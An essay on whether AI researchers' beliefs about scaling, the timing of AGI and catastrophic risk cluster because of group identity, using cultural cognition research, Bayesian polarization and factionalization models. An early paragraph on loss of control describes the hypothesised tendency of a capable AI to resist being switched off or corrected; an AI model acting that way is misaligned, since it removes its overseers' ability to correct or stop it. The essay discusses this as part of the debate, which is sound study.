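# Identity-protective cognition and belief clusters among AI researchers on catastrophic risk

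## The question and the ideas behind it

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the technology could cause a catastrophe, and their views on this tend to correlate with their views on other questions. For example, researchers who expect present methods to produce machines as capable as people are more likely to fear what such machines might do. But the expectation is a technical forecast of what happens when engineers build larger systems and train them on more data, while the fear depends on what goals those systems would have and whether people could control them. A researcher could therefore expect very capable machines soon and still think them safe.

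A belief cluster is a set of beliefs on different questions that people tend to hold or reject together. Clusters can form because people who have seen the same evidence and start from the same premises will often agree about several things at once. Research on public disputes over climate change, nuclear waste and gun control suggests another reason, which psychologists call identity-protective cognition. In those disputes, many people seem to judge evidence in a way that keeps their beliefs in line with those of a group they belong to.

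Governments and companies take advice from AI researchers, so it matters which explanation is right. If fifty researchers reached the same view separately, their agreement is much stronger evidence than if they absorbed it from one circle. People who share a circle are prone to correlated error, meaning they tend to be wrong in the same direction. Pooling their estimates (combining several probabilities into one by a stated rule) will not cancel a mistake they all make.

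### What the researchers disagree about

Much of the dispute is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs at or above human level across most intellectual work. Some definitions set a higher bar than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 AI experts that found two clusters of belief, asked about systems "better at STEM research than the best human scientists".

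According to the scaling view, existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI if given more computing power and data. Its opponents think the methods lack something. One of Field's respondents doubted that neural techniques could ever produce AGI, and another complained of naive extrapolation from a graph. On average, the AI safety researchers in the sample, who study how to keep advanced systems under control, were the most inclined to accept the scaling view and the least inclined to call catastrophic risk overstated. This difference between professions does not establish that the two beliefs go together in individual people.

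Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. Those who fear it often argue from instrumental convergence, the idea that a capable system will pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal. The usual example is staying switched on, since a system achieves nothing once it is switched off. If so, a system could resist correction even though nobody built it to do so. Sceptics reply that future systems will be tools without drives of their own, and that people can always turn off a tool that misbehaves. For some researchers this disagreement is a crux, a question whose answer would change their view on the main dispute.

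Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes mass death or comparable harm. An existential catastrophe is narrower, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. P(doom) is the informal name for the probability a person assigns to an AI-caused existential catastrophe. It usually combines the chance that someone builds AGI with the chance that catastrophe follows. An estimate conditional on AGI being built covers only the second.

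Published figures for P(doom) range from 0 to nearly 100 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a study of AI risk and economic growth, puts Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, at 0 per cent. It puts Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer and a Nobel laureate, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50 per cent. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy are close to 100 per cent. The heads of three AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI, have mentioned figures of roughly 10 to 25 per cent in interviews.

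These numbers are only loosely reliable. *The Economics of p(doom)* calls them "guesstimates" and takes its table of them from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Field traces the two extremes to social-media posts from 2023 and 2024, in which LeCun put the risk below 1 per cent and Yampolskiy put it at 99. Nobody asked all these people the same question, with the same definition and time limit. Differences in wording might explain a gap between 15 and 50 per cent, but they cannot plausibly explain one between 1 and 99.

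### From cultural theory to cultural cognition

The idea that group loyalty shapes beliefs about danger comes from anthropology. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), Douglas, a British anthropologist, and Wildavsky, an American political scientist, asked why people guard against some dangers and treat others as secondary. Their answer became the cultural theory of risk.

The theory sorts ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is the degree to which people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. "Grid" is the degree to which rank, sex, age or office fixes what a person may do. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the Yale law and psychology professor Dan Kahan draws two claims from this scheme. First, particular beliefs about danger suit particular ways of life, because calling an activity harmful invites people to restrict it and to blame those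 who engage in it. Second, individuals drift towards beliefs about danger that favour their own way of life.

The theory's main case was pollution. It predicts that individualists will doubt that pollution is a serious risk, because they value commerce and a serious risk would justify restricting it. Hierarchists should doubt it too, because the claim calls into question the competence of those in charge. Egalitarians who value solidarity already regard industry as a source of injustice, so they should find the claim easy to believe.

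Kahan and his collaborators kept the two dimensions but changed how beliefs were explained and how outlooks were measured. Douglas and Wildavsky had explained beliefs by their usefulness to a way of life, and many social scientists object that a way of life cannot act or want anything. Kahan's group looked instead for psychological processes in individuals. Earlier questionnaires used a separate scale for each outlook, so the same respondent could score high as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, and the theory then made no definite prediction about that person. Kahan's group used one scale for each dimension, which gives every respondent a single position. Their theory, cultural cognition, holds that people's values and group ties shape which risks they believe are real and which experts they trust.

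The term identity-protective cognition belongs to this second body of work. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, proposed it to explain the "white male effect", the finding that white men in the United States fear many risks less than women and minorities do. Braman and his co-authors attribute the effect to white men with hierarchical and individualistic values, who become sceptical when someone says that an activity central to their identity is harmful. A later survey of the literature, *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, defines the process more generally as the tendency to credit and dismiss evidence in patterns that match the beliefs prevailing in one's group.

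The general definition is the useful one for studying AI researchers. Kahan's group developed its scales on the American public, and Douglas complained about how American they were. There is no particular reason to expect AI researchers to divide along the same lines. The groups that matter to them may be a laboratory, an academic subfield or a circle of friends who worry about the same things.

### How a belief becomes a badge

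Kahan (2013), in *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection*, describes the process step by step. It starts when people come to associate a factual claim with membership of a group. Most claims never acquire such a meaning. A person's opinion of medical X-rays, for example, reveals little about their loyalties. When a claim does acquire it, members may think anyone who dissents is foolish or untrustworthy, and the dissenter may depend on them for friendship and a living.

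The threat then affects how the person handles evidence, usually without the person noticing. Imagine a laboratory where everybody expects AGI within a few years. A newcomer reads two papers, one reporting that progress has slowed and the other that it has sped up. The newcomer looks for errors in the first paper and for replies to it, but accepts the second after a glance at the abstract. In a university department that regards talk of catastrophe as science fiction, a newcomer could scrutinize a paper on AI deception in the same way. Neither person has lied or consciously conformed, and each could give reasons, some of which may be good.

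In Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, the same idea takes a mathematical form. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, can be written as

prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds.

The likelihood ratio measures how much better the new evidence fits the hypothesis than the alternative. Suppose two researchers both start with odds of 1 to 4 that advanced AI will resist human control, a probability of 20 per cent. A new experiment then produces a result that, on its technical merits, is three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. One researcher gives it that weight and moves to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. The other, whose colleagues laugh at the hypothesis, finds fault with the experiment, gives it a ratio of 1 and stays at 20 per cent. Both have done the multiplication correctly. Group loyalty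 affects the choice of likelihood ratio, which Bayes' theorem does not determine.

A stated belief may therefore reflect both what a person has learned and which group they identify with. Kahan, in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem*, argues that people reason both to learn what scientists know and to express who they are. His example is a true-or-false question on whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. Among Americans with average science comprehension, the relatively non-religious have about an 80 per cent chance of answering "true", and the relatively religious about 30 per cent. When the question begins with "according to the theory of evolution", the gap disappears. The religious respondents knew what the theory held, but answering the original question also meant declaring an allegiance. A researcher's P(doom) could also be such a declaration,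 at least in part, and a survey that collects only the number cannot separate the declaration from the researcher's estimate of the risk.

### Why it can be rational, and for whom

Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, argues that identity protection often serves the individual well. An ordinary citizen who is wrong about climate change suffers nothing from the error, because one person's vote, purchases and conversation are too small to change the climate or the law. The same citizen may suffer a good deal for disagreeing with friends and workmates. That citizen therefore benefits from holding the group's belief, whether or not it is true, and people who reason well can use their skill to defend it. But when everybody reasons this way, society as a whole is harmed, because it fails to agree on evidence that all of its members need.

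The argument assumes that the believer has no influence, which is plainly untrue of some AI researchers. The head of a leading laboratory decides what to train and when to release it, and a mistaken belief about danger could harm that person as much as anyone. But most researchers, such as doctoral students or engineers in large teams, have little effect on whether AI ends in catastrophe. Any catastrophe would come later and affect everyone, whereas a colleague's contempt is immediate and affects only the researcher. Their incentives therefore look much like those of Kahan's citizen.

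Researchers' incentives to be accurate differ from one question to the next. Someone who spends two years on a method that fails to scale loses that work, which is a strong reason to be right about scaling. Researchers get no comparable feedback when they are wrong about extinction. If identity protection operates among AI researchers at all, it should affect their views on catastrophe more than their views on the technical questions closest to their daily work.

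Kahan suggests that professional judgement, the habits of mind people acquire through long practice in a field, could also protect experts from identity-protective reasoning within that field. He cites an experiment in which judges and lawyers resisted such reasoning on legal problems but not on other matters. He allows, however, that this protection could fail when a scientist's standing depends on a particular factual claim, as seemed to happen among researchers for and against parapsychology. In 2016 he thought there was too little evidence on scientists to decide between these conjectures.

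AI risk is an awkward case for both of them, because it is unclear whose field it is. Field quotes Yampolskiy's point that most AI researchers specialize in a subfield, such as computer vision, and that this doesn't make them experts on safety, any more than writing software makes someone an expert on cybersecurity. He is right, but the warning about professional standing applies to his side too. Researchers who have spent their careers on the dangers of AI have something to lose if the dangers turn out to be small, just as those who have spent their careers building AI do if the dangers turn out to be large.

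### Money, stubbornness and conformity

Other motives, most obviously money, can produce beliefs that look like group loyalty. Kahan treats identity protection as one kind of motivated reasoning, in which people unconsciously fit evidence to some goal other than truth, and lists rationalising self-serving behaviour as a different kind. An engineer with shares in an AI company has a financial reason to think the product safe, whatever the engineer's friends believe. If money is the cause, beliefs should follow a person's financial stake and change when it does, whereas identity should make them follow the community, even among people with nothing to gain. If the motive were simply financial, we would expect much lower estimates from the company heads who put the risk at 10 to 25 per cent, though they may also profit from a reputation for building something powerful.

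Confirmation bias is harder to tell apart from identity protection. People with this bias give more weight to evidence that agrees with what they already believe. In terms of Bayes' theorem, the prior belief determines the likelihood ratio. In identity-protective cognition, the wish to stay in good standing with the group shapes both, so an observer sees the same agreement between them. Kahan proposes separating the two biases by keeping the evidence fixed and changing what accepting it would mean for the group. This should change how people protecting an identity judge the evidence, but not how people merely attached to an old opinion judge it. Unfamiliar issues provide another test, because people with no prior opinion to confirm may still divide by group.

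Conformity means going along with the people around one. It need not involve evidence, and it can be purely outward, as when a researcher worries about catastrophe at home but keeps quiet about it at work. It can also be sensible, since a well-informed colleague's opinion is itself evidence. Identity-protective cognition, by contrast, produces beliefs that a person sincerely holds and will defend with arguments. The distinction is not sharp, however. Kahan regards following one's peers as the low-effort way to reach the group's position, good enough for most people most of the time. People who are skilled at careful reasoning can also work through the technical evidence and find grounds for resisting whatever threatens that position. His account therefore predicts that such people, AI researchers among them, will be more divided than everyone else.

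The first question about AI researchers is whether their beliefs about scaling, the arrival of AGI and catastrophe cluster together, and how strongly. The second is what causes any clustering. Evidence that the beliefs cluster cannot settle the cause, because shared premises, financial interests, stubbornness and group loyalty can all produce the same correlation in a survey.

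## How beliefs can cluster with or without group identity

Researchers' beliefs about scaling, the arrival of AGI and catastrophe could be correlated for at least six reasons, only one of which involves protecting an identity.

One belief may be a reason for another. If current methods can produce AGI, it will probably arrive sooner, which raises the chance of an AI catastrophe by any given date. Researchers may also start from different views of intelligence. Some think of it as a single power that could grow far beyond the human level, while others think of it as a collection of skills that each require their own data and years of engineering. The first view makes early AGI more plausible and also makes AGI seem harder to control, so it could lead researchers to hold both beliefs even if neither supports the other.

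Researchers also see different evidence. An engineer at a leading laboratory may work every day with models that outsiders have never used. Nobody can check everything, so people rely on others, and those who rely on the same few experts will pick up the same opinions on many subjects. This can happen without group loyalty. *How Partisanship Can Moderate the Influence of Communicated Information on the Beliefs* (2024) argues that people may trust their own side more because they infer it is more likely to be right. There is an example in *Ingroup deference*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. One commenter reasons that effective altruists deserve some deference because they have long been more open than other people to possibilities that sound like science fiction, and because such possibilities have increasingly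 come about.

Beliefs also influence which jobs people choose. Someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has a reason to go into AI safety, and someone who finds the idea absurd will not apply. Safety researchers would then differ from their colleagues, as they did in Field's survey, even if nobody changed their mind after being hired.

The remaining explanation is identity protection, which can work alongside the others. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, by Little, models people who want to reach a certain conclusion but also want their beliefs to be plausible together, so the wish affects related beliefs too. For example, an engineer who wants to think their work is harmless might come to believe that AGI is far off, that it would be easy to control and that the people who warn about it are unreliable. These beliefs support one another, but the engineer holds them because of the wish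 to see the work as harmless.

### A correlation that needs no bias

Suppose two researchers, Anna and Ben, agree that AGI would bring a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Anna puts the chance of AGI within twenty years at 80 per cent and Ben puts it at 10. Their overall risks of a catastrophe from AGI built in that period are

Anna: 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, or 16 per cent

Ben: 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 2 per cent.

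Anna's figure is eight times Ben's, although they agree completely about how dangerous AGI would be. In a survey of many people like them, those who accept the scaling view would report much higher risks of catastrophe than those who reject it, even if none of them were biased.

Researchers disagree about how dangerous AGI would be as well as when it will arrive. In a hypothetical group of four, each person holds a different combination of an 80 or 10 per cent chance of AGI by a given date and a 20 or 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if it comes. Their overall risks are 16, 4, 2 and 0.5 per cent. Within this group, views on the date are unrelated to views on the danger. Yet the correlation between the chance of AGI and the overall risk is about 0.72, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A survey that asks only for P(doom) and a date for AGI should therefore find a strong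 correlation whatever the psychology of its respondents.

If people who expect AGI soon also give a higher conditional estimate (the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives), multiplication cannot explain the correlation. There must be another reason, though it could be a good one. An early AGI leaves less time to learn how to control it, and an AGI made by enlarging today's neural networks may be harder to understand than one that engineers design piece by piece. Anna and Ben may also have different machines in mind when they answer, because Ben has to imagine that he was wrong about the technology.

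The way a survey recruits people can also produce this correlation. Suppose the four types of researcher are equally common in the field, but only those who combine a high chance of AGI with a high conditional estimate, for an overall risk of 16 per cent, go into AI safety. A survey that recruits 100 people from safety organisations and 100 from the field at large will contain 125 people of this type and 25 of each other type. The correlation between the two estimates is 0.33 in the survey, although it is zero in the field as a whole.

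### How the same evidence can drive people apart

Researchers can read the same papers and grow further apart in their beliefs without being biased. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) worked out when this can happen by representing beliefs as Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it influences. In their analysis, two people agree on the diagram and all its conditional probabilities, and differ only in their prior beliefs about the variables that no arrows enter. If every path from those variables to the data passes through the disputed hypothesis, new data must move both people in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if some other belief affects how they interpret the data.

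Jern and colleagues apply this to a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study that found it deterred crime and another that found it did not, and both groups became more confident in their views. Suppose a supporter is 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters crime, but also 80 per cent sure that most experts think it does not. An opponent believes the reverse on both points, with the same confidence. Both assume that a study has a 90 per cent chance of finding the truth when the experts are right, and that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes either result equally likely.

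Two conflicting studies are then evidence that the experts are wrong. The chance of getting the two results in a given order is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if the experts are wrong, but only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if they are right. The supporter and the opponent each think the experts are on the other side, so both become more confident in their own views. The supporter's estimate rises from 80 per cent to about 88, and the opponent's falls from 20 to about 12.

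AI researchers who fear catastrophe may think most of the field is complacent, while sceptics may think most of it has fallen for hype. Two conflicting papers on whether models deceive their users could then make each side more confident in its view.

When Jern and colleagues filled suitable networks with random probabilities, the two reasoners moved apart in between 4.8 and 11.7 per cent of trials, depending on the network and how the probabilities were drawn. They also ran an experiment in which 417 people diagnosed an imaginary patient from a chart of past cases and two contradictory test results. In one condition, Bayes' theorem implied that participants should become more certain of their first diagnosis. Among those reminded that the tests could not both be accurate, 43 per cent did, compared with 22 per cent in a control group. Where the theorem implied that they should become less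 certain, 63 per cent did, compared with 39 per cent in the control group. Many people's answers did not fit the theorem, and Jern and colleagues claim only "qualified support" for their account. They do not claim that the people in the 1979 experiment reasoned like the imaginary supporter and opponent, only that the experiment cannot rule it out.

*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) uses an example about economic and immigration policy to show that evidence can also push people apart on several questions at once. The table applies the example's numbers to AI. A worried researcher and a sceptic consider whether scaling will produce AGI and whether AGI would be dangerous. They then learn that the answers go together, perhaps because someone shows that the methods that scale are exactly those that nobody can control. This discovery gives them no evidence about whether scaling will work.

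| | Worried, before | Worried, after | Sceptic, before | Sceptic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling works, AGI dangerous | 37.5% | 75% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Scaling works, AGI safe | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Scaling fails, AGI dangerous | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Scaling fails, AGI safe | 12.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 75% |

The worried researcher's probability that scaling works rises from 62.5 to 75 per cent, and the sceptic's falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent. Their probabilities that AGI would be dangerous change in the same way. Both have followed Bayes' theorem, and the discovery has made each researcher's beliefs more consistent and increased the disagreement between them.

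But both researchers have doubled their probability that scaling works and AGI is dangerous, the combination that matters most for P(doom). A single piece of shared evidence can drive Bayesian reasoners apart on each question and on the combination, but Danenberg proves that an endless run of it cannot leave them further apart on all of these. If two camps of AI researchers kept separating in this way while seeing the same evidence, standard Bayesian learning would be a poor explanation.

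Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, extends the idea to whole populations. In one simulation, 40 agents start with random opinions about whether the air pressure is low and whether a barometer works. Those who trust the barometer take a low reading as a sign of low pressure, while those who think it is systematically wrong take the same reading as a sign of high pressure. After 20 identical pieces of evidence about the reading, the agents have split into two groups that disagree about both the pressure and the barometer. A laboratory's announcement that its new model is dangerous could divide people in the same way. People who trust the laboratory would become more worried, while people who think it exaggerates to attract investors might become less worried. Opinions about AI companies would then correlate with opinions about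 AI risk, even though everyone had read the same announcement.

### Factions that grow from mistrust

In Freeborn's simulation, the beliefs are related to one another. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, found that even unrelated beliefs can become correlated if people discount evidence from those they disagree with.

Each agent in their model faces two unrelated problems, like a doctor choosing treatments for two different illnesses. Each problem has a familiar option that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better, although the agents do not know this. They start with random opinions about the new options, try whichever they think best, and honestly report their results to everyone. When the agents take these reports at face value, they always end up agreeing, sometimes on the wrong answer.

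Weatherall and O'Connor then introduced mistrust. An agent who hears a report of a result E updates a hypothesis H by a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

new P(H) = P(H given E) × new P(E) + P(H given not-E) × new P(not-E).

The agent works out what to believe if the report is true and what to believe if it is false, and then averages the two according to how far the report seems credible. That credibility depends on how much the agent and the reporter disagree:

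new P(E) = 1 − d × m × (1 − P(E)), or 0 if this would be negative.

Here P(E) is the probability the agent gave the result before hearing of it, m is the general level of mistrust, and d is the distance between the two agents' beliefs. This distance is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on each problem.

Suppose m is 2 and a listener thinks a result is 75 per cent likely before hearing a report of it. If the distance d between the listener's and reporter's beliefs is 0.25, the report makes the listener 87.5 per cent sure that the result occurred. At a distance of 0.5, the report has no effect. At a distance of 1, the listener's confidence falls to 50 per cent, and the listener moves away from whatever the reporter's evidence supports. In general, a report has no effect when d × m equals 1 and backfires when d × m is greater than 1. Weatherall and O'Connor also ran a version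 without backfiring, in which agents ignore those whose beliefs are too distant from their own.

Because d covers both problems, disagreement about one spreads to the other. Suppose Anna and Ben are at 90 and 10 per cent on an old problem and both at 50 per cent on a new one, so that d, the distance between them, is 0.8. With m at 2, each rejects the other's evidence on the new problem, although they have never disagreed about it. From then on they will listen to different people, and their opinions on the new problem are likely to diverge.

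Weatherall and O'Connor ran the model 1,024 times for each combination of settings. The agents usually agreed on the truth when mistrust was low and almost always split on both problems when it was very high. In every setting, the two beliefs correlated more strongly than in a comparison model where trust on each problem depended on that problem alone. The correlation peaked at moderate mistrust, because extreme mistrust split the population into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. Mistrust also made the agents less accurate, because those with a false belief had stopped testing the better option and ignored agents who were still testing it.

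These agents have no group to be loyal to and want only the truth. Their rule is also defensible, since someone who keeps reaching answers you think are wrong does look like a poor source. Still, an observer would see two camps, each with its own set of opinions and each distrusting the other's evidence, and might well attribute the split to group identity.

The model shows that mistrust is enough to create factions, but not that it created any particular one. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the result could change if agents judged each other differently. For example, if they judged each other by the belief on which they were closest, having more subjects to discuss could bring them together. The model's agents also never lie, but real companies and campaigners may have reasons to mislead, so mistrust can be useful.

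The model is hard to apply to AI for another reason. In a version where the agents began split on one problem, they often split along the same line on the other, but which camp took which side varied randomly between runs. If mistrust alone had linked researchers' beliefs, expecting AGI soon would be as likely to become paired with confidence about safety as with fear. Some enthusiasts do expect AGI soon and are confident about safety. But if people who expect AGI soon are usually fearful, even in communities that have little contact with each other, the content of the beliefs probably helps explain the pairing.

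### Whether a bundle of beliefs should lower confidence

Clustering might itself be a reason to doubt the beliefs in a cluster. Joshi makes this argument about American politics in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*. He lists nine issues, including abortion, gun control, immigration and the minimum wage, and argues that a position on one does not commit anyone to a position on another. In a survey of 406 Americans, however, support for a higher minimum wage had a correlation of 0.44 with the belief that the police target African Americans unfairly, and a single left–right dimension accounted for 44 per cent of the variation across all nine issues.

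Joshi argues that if one side were right about everything, the other would be wrong about everything they dispute, which is far worse than guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of nine questions would get them all wrong only once in 512 attempts, on average. Ignorance does not produce this pattern either. If members of the public took a hard physics test, their wrong answers would be scattered, and only the physicists' answers would form a cluster. One basic error can make a person wrong about many things, as when an engineer who has the wrong figure for the Moon's gravity miscalculates every landing. But Joshi finds it hard to see what single error could mislead someone about both guns and wages. He thinks it more likely that people on both sides have absorbed their opinions from their surroundings or seen a biased selection of the evidence, and he concludes that they should all be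 less confident.

The argument is weak when applied to the three disputed beliefs among AI researchers. Joshi accepts that clustering raises no special problem when one principle underlies all the disputed positions. Like the engineer, a researcher who misjudges what neural networks can learn will be wrong about scaling, the date of AGI and the overall risk together. With only three questions, consistent error is also unsurprising, since someone answering by coin flip would get all three wrong one time in eight.

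A larger cluster of beliefs would give more reason to suspect group identity. Suppose people who expect AGI soon also tended to agree about whether machines can be conscious, whether companies should release their models for anyone to use, and whether chatbots discriminate against minorities. No single mistake about neural networks could explain their agreement on all these questions.

Hedden, in *The Rational Partisan*, thinks that even a bundle of unrelated beliefs need not be suspicious. If everyone who thinks independently in a large population has a 60 per cent chance of being right on each of ten yes-or-no questions, only about 0.6 per cent of them will be right on all ten. Every other set of answers is rarer, however, so independent thinkers will cluster around the correct answers. A second cluster can form when people copy all their answers from an opinion leader who has made some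 mistakes. Someone at the centre of one of the two clusters then has roughly an even chance of being right about everything, which is much better than 0.6 per cent.

Hedden's model is less reassuring than it sounds, because it implies that a person's confidence in any disputed answer should fall from 60 per cent to about 50 if nothing else shows which cluster is right. Hedden and Joshi therefore both recommend less confidence on the questions that divide the two sides. The model also produces a noticeable cluster only in a large population. Among a thousand independent thinkers, about six would get all ten questions right and about four would give each set of answers with a single mistake, a difference too small to notice. Finally, it assumes that people do better than chance, which is hard to establish for a question like extinction, because nobody has been able to check their answers.

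Hedden allows that technical evidence can break the tie, and a researcher who has examined that evidence carefully may be entitled to stay confident. But if identity has affected how the researcher examined it, the confidence is misplaced, and the researcher may be unable to tell.

### Tests that separate the explanations

Several kinds of evidence could help to distinguish the explanations, although each leaves room for more than one.

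1. Correlations between independent claims. Researchers can be asked about matters that have no bearing on each other, such as the date of AGI and whether chatbots discriminate. If the answers correlate, logical dependence is not the reason. Mistrust of the kind Weatherall and O'Connor describe, selection into jobs and identity protection all remain possible.

2. Conditional estimates. A survey can ask for the chance of catastrophe on the assumption that a particular kind of AGI arrives in a particular year. This removes the effect of multiplication, and fixing the year also removes the argument that an early AGI leaves less time to prepare. Any correlation that remains with the respondent's own forecast for AGI needs another explanation, such as a shared worldview, the way the survey recruited people or group loyalty.

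3. Uneven scrutiny of evidence. An experimenter can give people the same study with its result reversed for half of them, and see whether they find more faults when they dislike the result. This alone does not prove bias, because it is reasonable to be suspicious of a surprising finding. Druckman and McGrath (2019), in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, argue that the evidence from climate change fits equally well with people who want to be accurate but disagree about what is credible. A stricter test is to record people's beliefs beforehand and calculate how far the evidence should move them. *Bayesian or biased?* did this for political beliefs and found that more analytical people came closer to the calculated answer, contrary to Kahan's prediction that skilled reasoners will be more divided.

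4. Response to group cues. Kahan's test keeps the evidence fixed and changes what accepting it would mean for the group. Telling people what their colleagues think is a poor way to make that change, because colleagues' opinions are evidence too. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, argues that the experiment has to change the motive itself, and that earlier studies have not done so cleanly. One possibility is to remind some participants of their membership without telling them anything about what other members believe.

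5. Response to new events. Researchers can say in advance how a given event would change their estimates, and others can later check whether it did. Following the same people over time would also show whether they were worried before they joined a safety organisation or became so afterwards. A change that they could have foreseen is a warning sign. Under standard Bayesian reasoning, the average of the probabilities you expect to hold next year must equal the one you hold now, so a student at 20 per cent who expects a new job to raise this to 40 should already have moved. Dorst, in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, argues that people who sort themselves into political camps often break this rule. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, adds that predictable changes can still be rational if the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that the right response to it is not obvious. Much of the evidence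 about catastrophe is like that, so the most useful events are those with a clear outcome, such as whether a model passes a named test by a named date.

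## Experiments on the public and on trained professionals

Most experiments on identity-protective cognition have tested members of the American public on contested subjects such as guns and climate change. Participants usually judge evidence more favourably when it suits their political side, but the reason is much less clear. Other researchers have mostly failed to replicate the best-known result, that people who are good with numbers are the most biased. There is less research on judges and scientists, who resemble AI researchers more closely than the public does.

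### Whom people accept as an expert

In *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman tested whether people choose experts based on what the experts conclude. They described an invented climate scientist to about 1,500 American adults, giving him a doctorate from one leading university, a chair at another and membership in the National Academy of Sciences. Some participants read an extract from his book calling climate change a proven danger, and others read one calling the evidence inconclusive. All participants then said whether he was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert. The team did the same with invented scientists who wrote about nuclear waste and concealed handguns.

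When the climate scientist described a proven danger, participants with hierarchical and individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely to accept him as an expert than those with egalitarian and communal values. When he had the same credentials but called the evidence inconclusive, the egalitarian and communal participants were over 50 points less likely than the other group to accept him. In a related survey, the cultural groups also disagreed about what most scientists believe, and no group was consistently right, judging by the National Academy's reports.

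These results do not have to come from group loyalty. Suppose two readers are both 80 per cent sure that a professor with this record is a real expert. They think a real expert reaches the right conclusion nine times in ten, and an impostor half the time. One reader is 90 per cent sure that climate change is dangerous and the other is only 10 per cent sure. The professor then writes that it is not dangerous. The chance that a real expert would write this is

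first reader: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

second reader: 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

Both readers think there is a 50 per cent chance that an impostor would write it. By Bayes' theorem, the first reader's confidence in the professor falls from 80 per cent to 59 per cent, while the second's rises to 87 per cent, though neither has thought about what their friends believe. Gaps as large as those in the experiment require more extreme starting beliefs, which many people have about climate change.

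Whatever its cause, this habit makes it hard for researchers to judge how far experts in their own field agree. An AI researcher who thinks that only people worried about catastrophe have studied the subject seriously will find that nearly all serious researchers agree, while a sceptic who dismisses the same people as cranks will find a different consensus.

### Does knowledge bring people together?

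In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 American adults to test whether public disputes about risk come from ignorance. If they do, people who know more science should agree more. They measured people's knowledge of basic science and skill with numbers, and asked them to rate the danger of climate change from 0 to 10. Concern fell slightly as scores rose. Egalitarians were more worried than hierarchical individualists, and the gap was widest among high scorers.

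In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs on controversial science topics*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) also found, using another national survey, that better-educated Americans were more divided by politics or religion on stem-cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change. There was little such division over genetically modified food or nanotechnology, which suggests that education increases disagreement only on issues where political or religious groups already disagree.

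The pattern is therefore well supported, but both studies are correlational. Educated people also follow politics more closely, so they know better what their side thinks and have heard more of its arguments. Those on opposite sides might therefore disagree more even if they reasoned without bias. Bayesian polarisation, in which people with different background beliefs draw opposite lessons from the same evidence, could have the same effect. An experimenter has to observe how skilled people reason to show that they use their skill to protect a belief.

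### One table, two labels

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, used a puzzle that most people get wrong. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of four numbers showing the results of an invented study. Some participants saw a trial of a skin cream, and others saw a comparison of cities that had banned concealed handguns with cities that had not. The example below, which uses figures from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, shows why the puzzle is hard.

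| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime increased in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban (75 per cent) and in 107 of the 128 cities without one (84 per cent), so the cities with a ban did better. A hasty reader concludes that the ban made things worse, because crime increased in 223 cities with a ban and decreased in only 75, or because 223 is more than 107. If the "increased" and "decreased" column headings were swapped, the same numbers would mean that the cities with a ban did worse.

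Kahan's team assigned each participant to one of four conditions, one for each version of each table. They used nine word problems to measure numeracy, which is skill with numbers and the disposition to use it. They also combined party and ideology into a single left-right scale.

Overall, 59 per cent of participants chose the wrong answer. Numeracy helped a great deal with the skin-cream problem. About 75 per cent of those in the top tenth for numeracy solved it, and politics made no difference. In the gun-control conditions, only 57 per cent of the same group were right. Numerate people on the left did well when the table showed that a ban reduced crime, but numeracy hardly helped them when it showed that a ban increased crime. The pattern was reversed for people on the right.

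Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who would welcome the correct answer with people who would not. Among people who solved seven of the nine word problems, those who would welcome the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly. Among people who solved only three, the gap was 25 points.

Their explanation is that people begin with the hasty reading and stop there if they like it. If they dislike it, they look harder, but only the numerate can find the mistake. The numerate therefore make the same mistake as everyone else when they like the hasty reading. A skilled AI researcher might similarly find the real flaw in a paper that threatens their side and overlook the same flaw in one that supports it.

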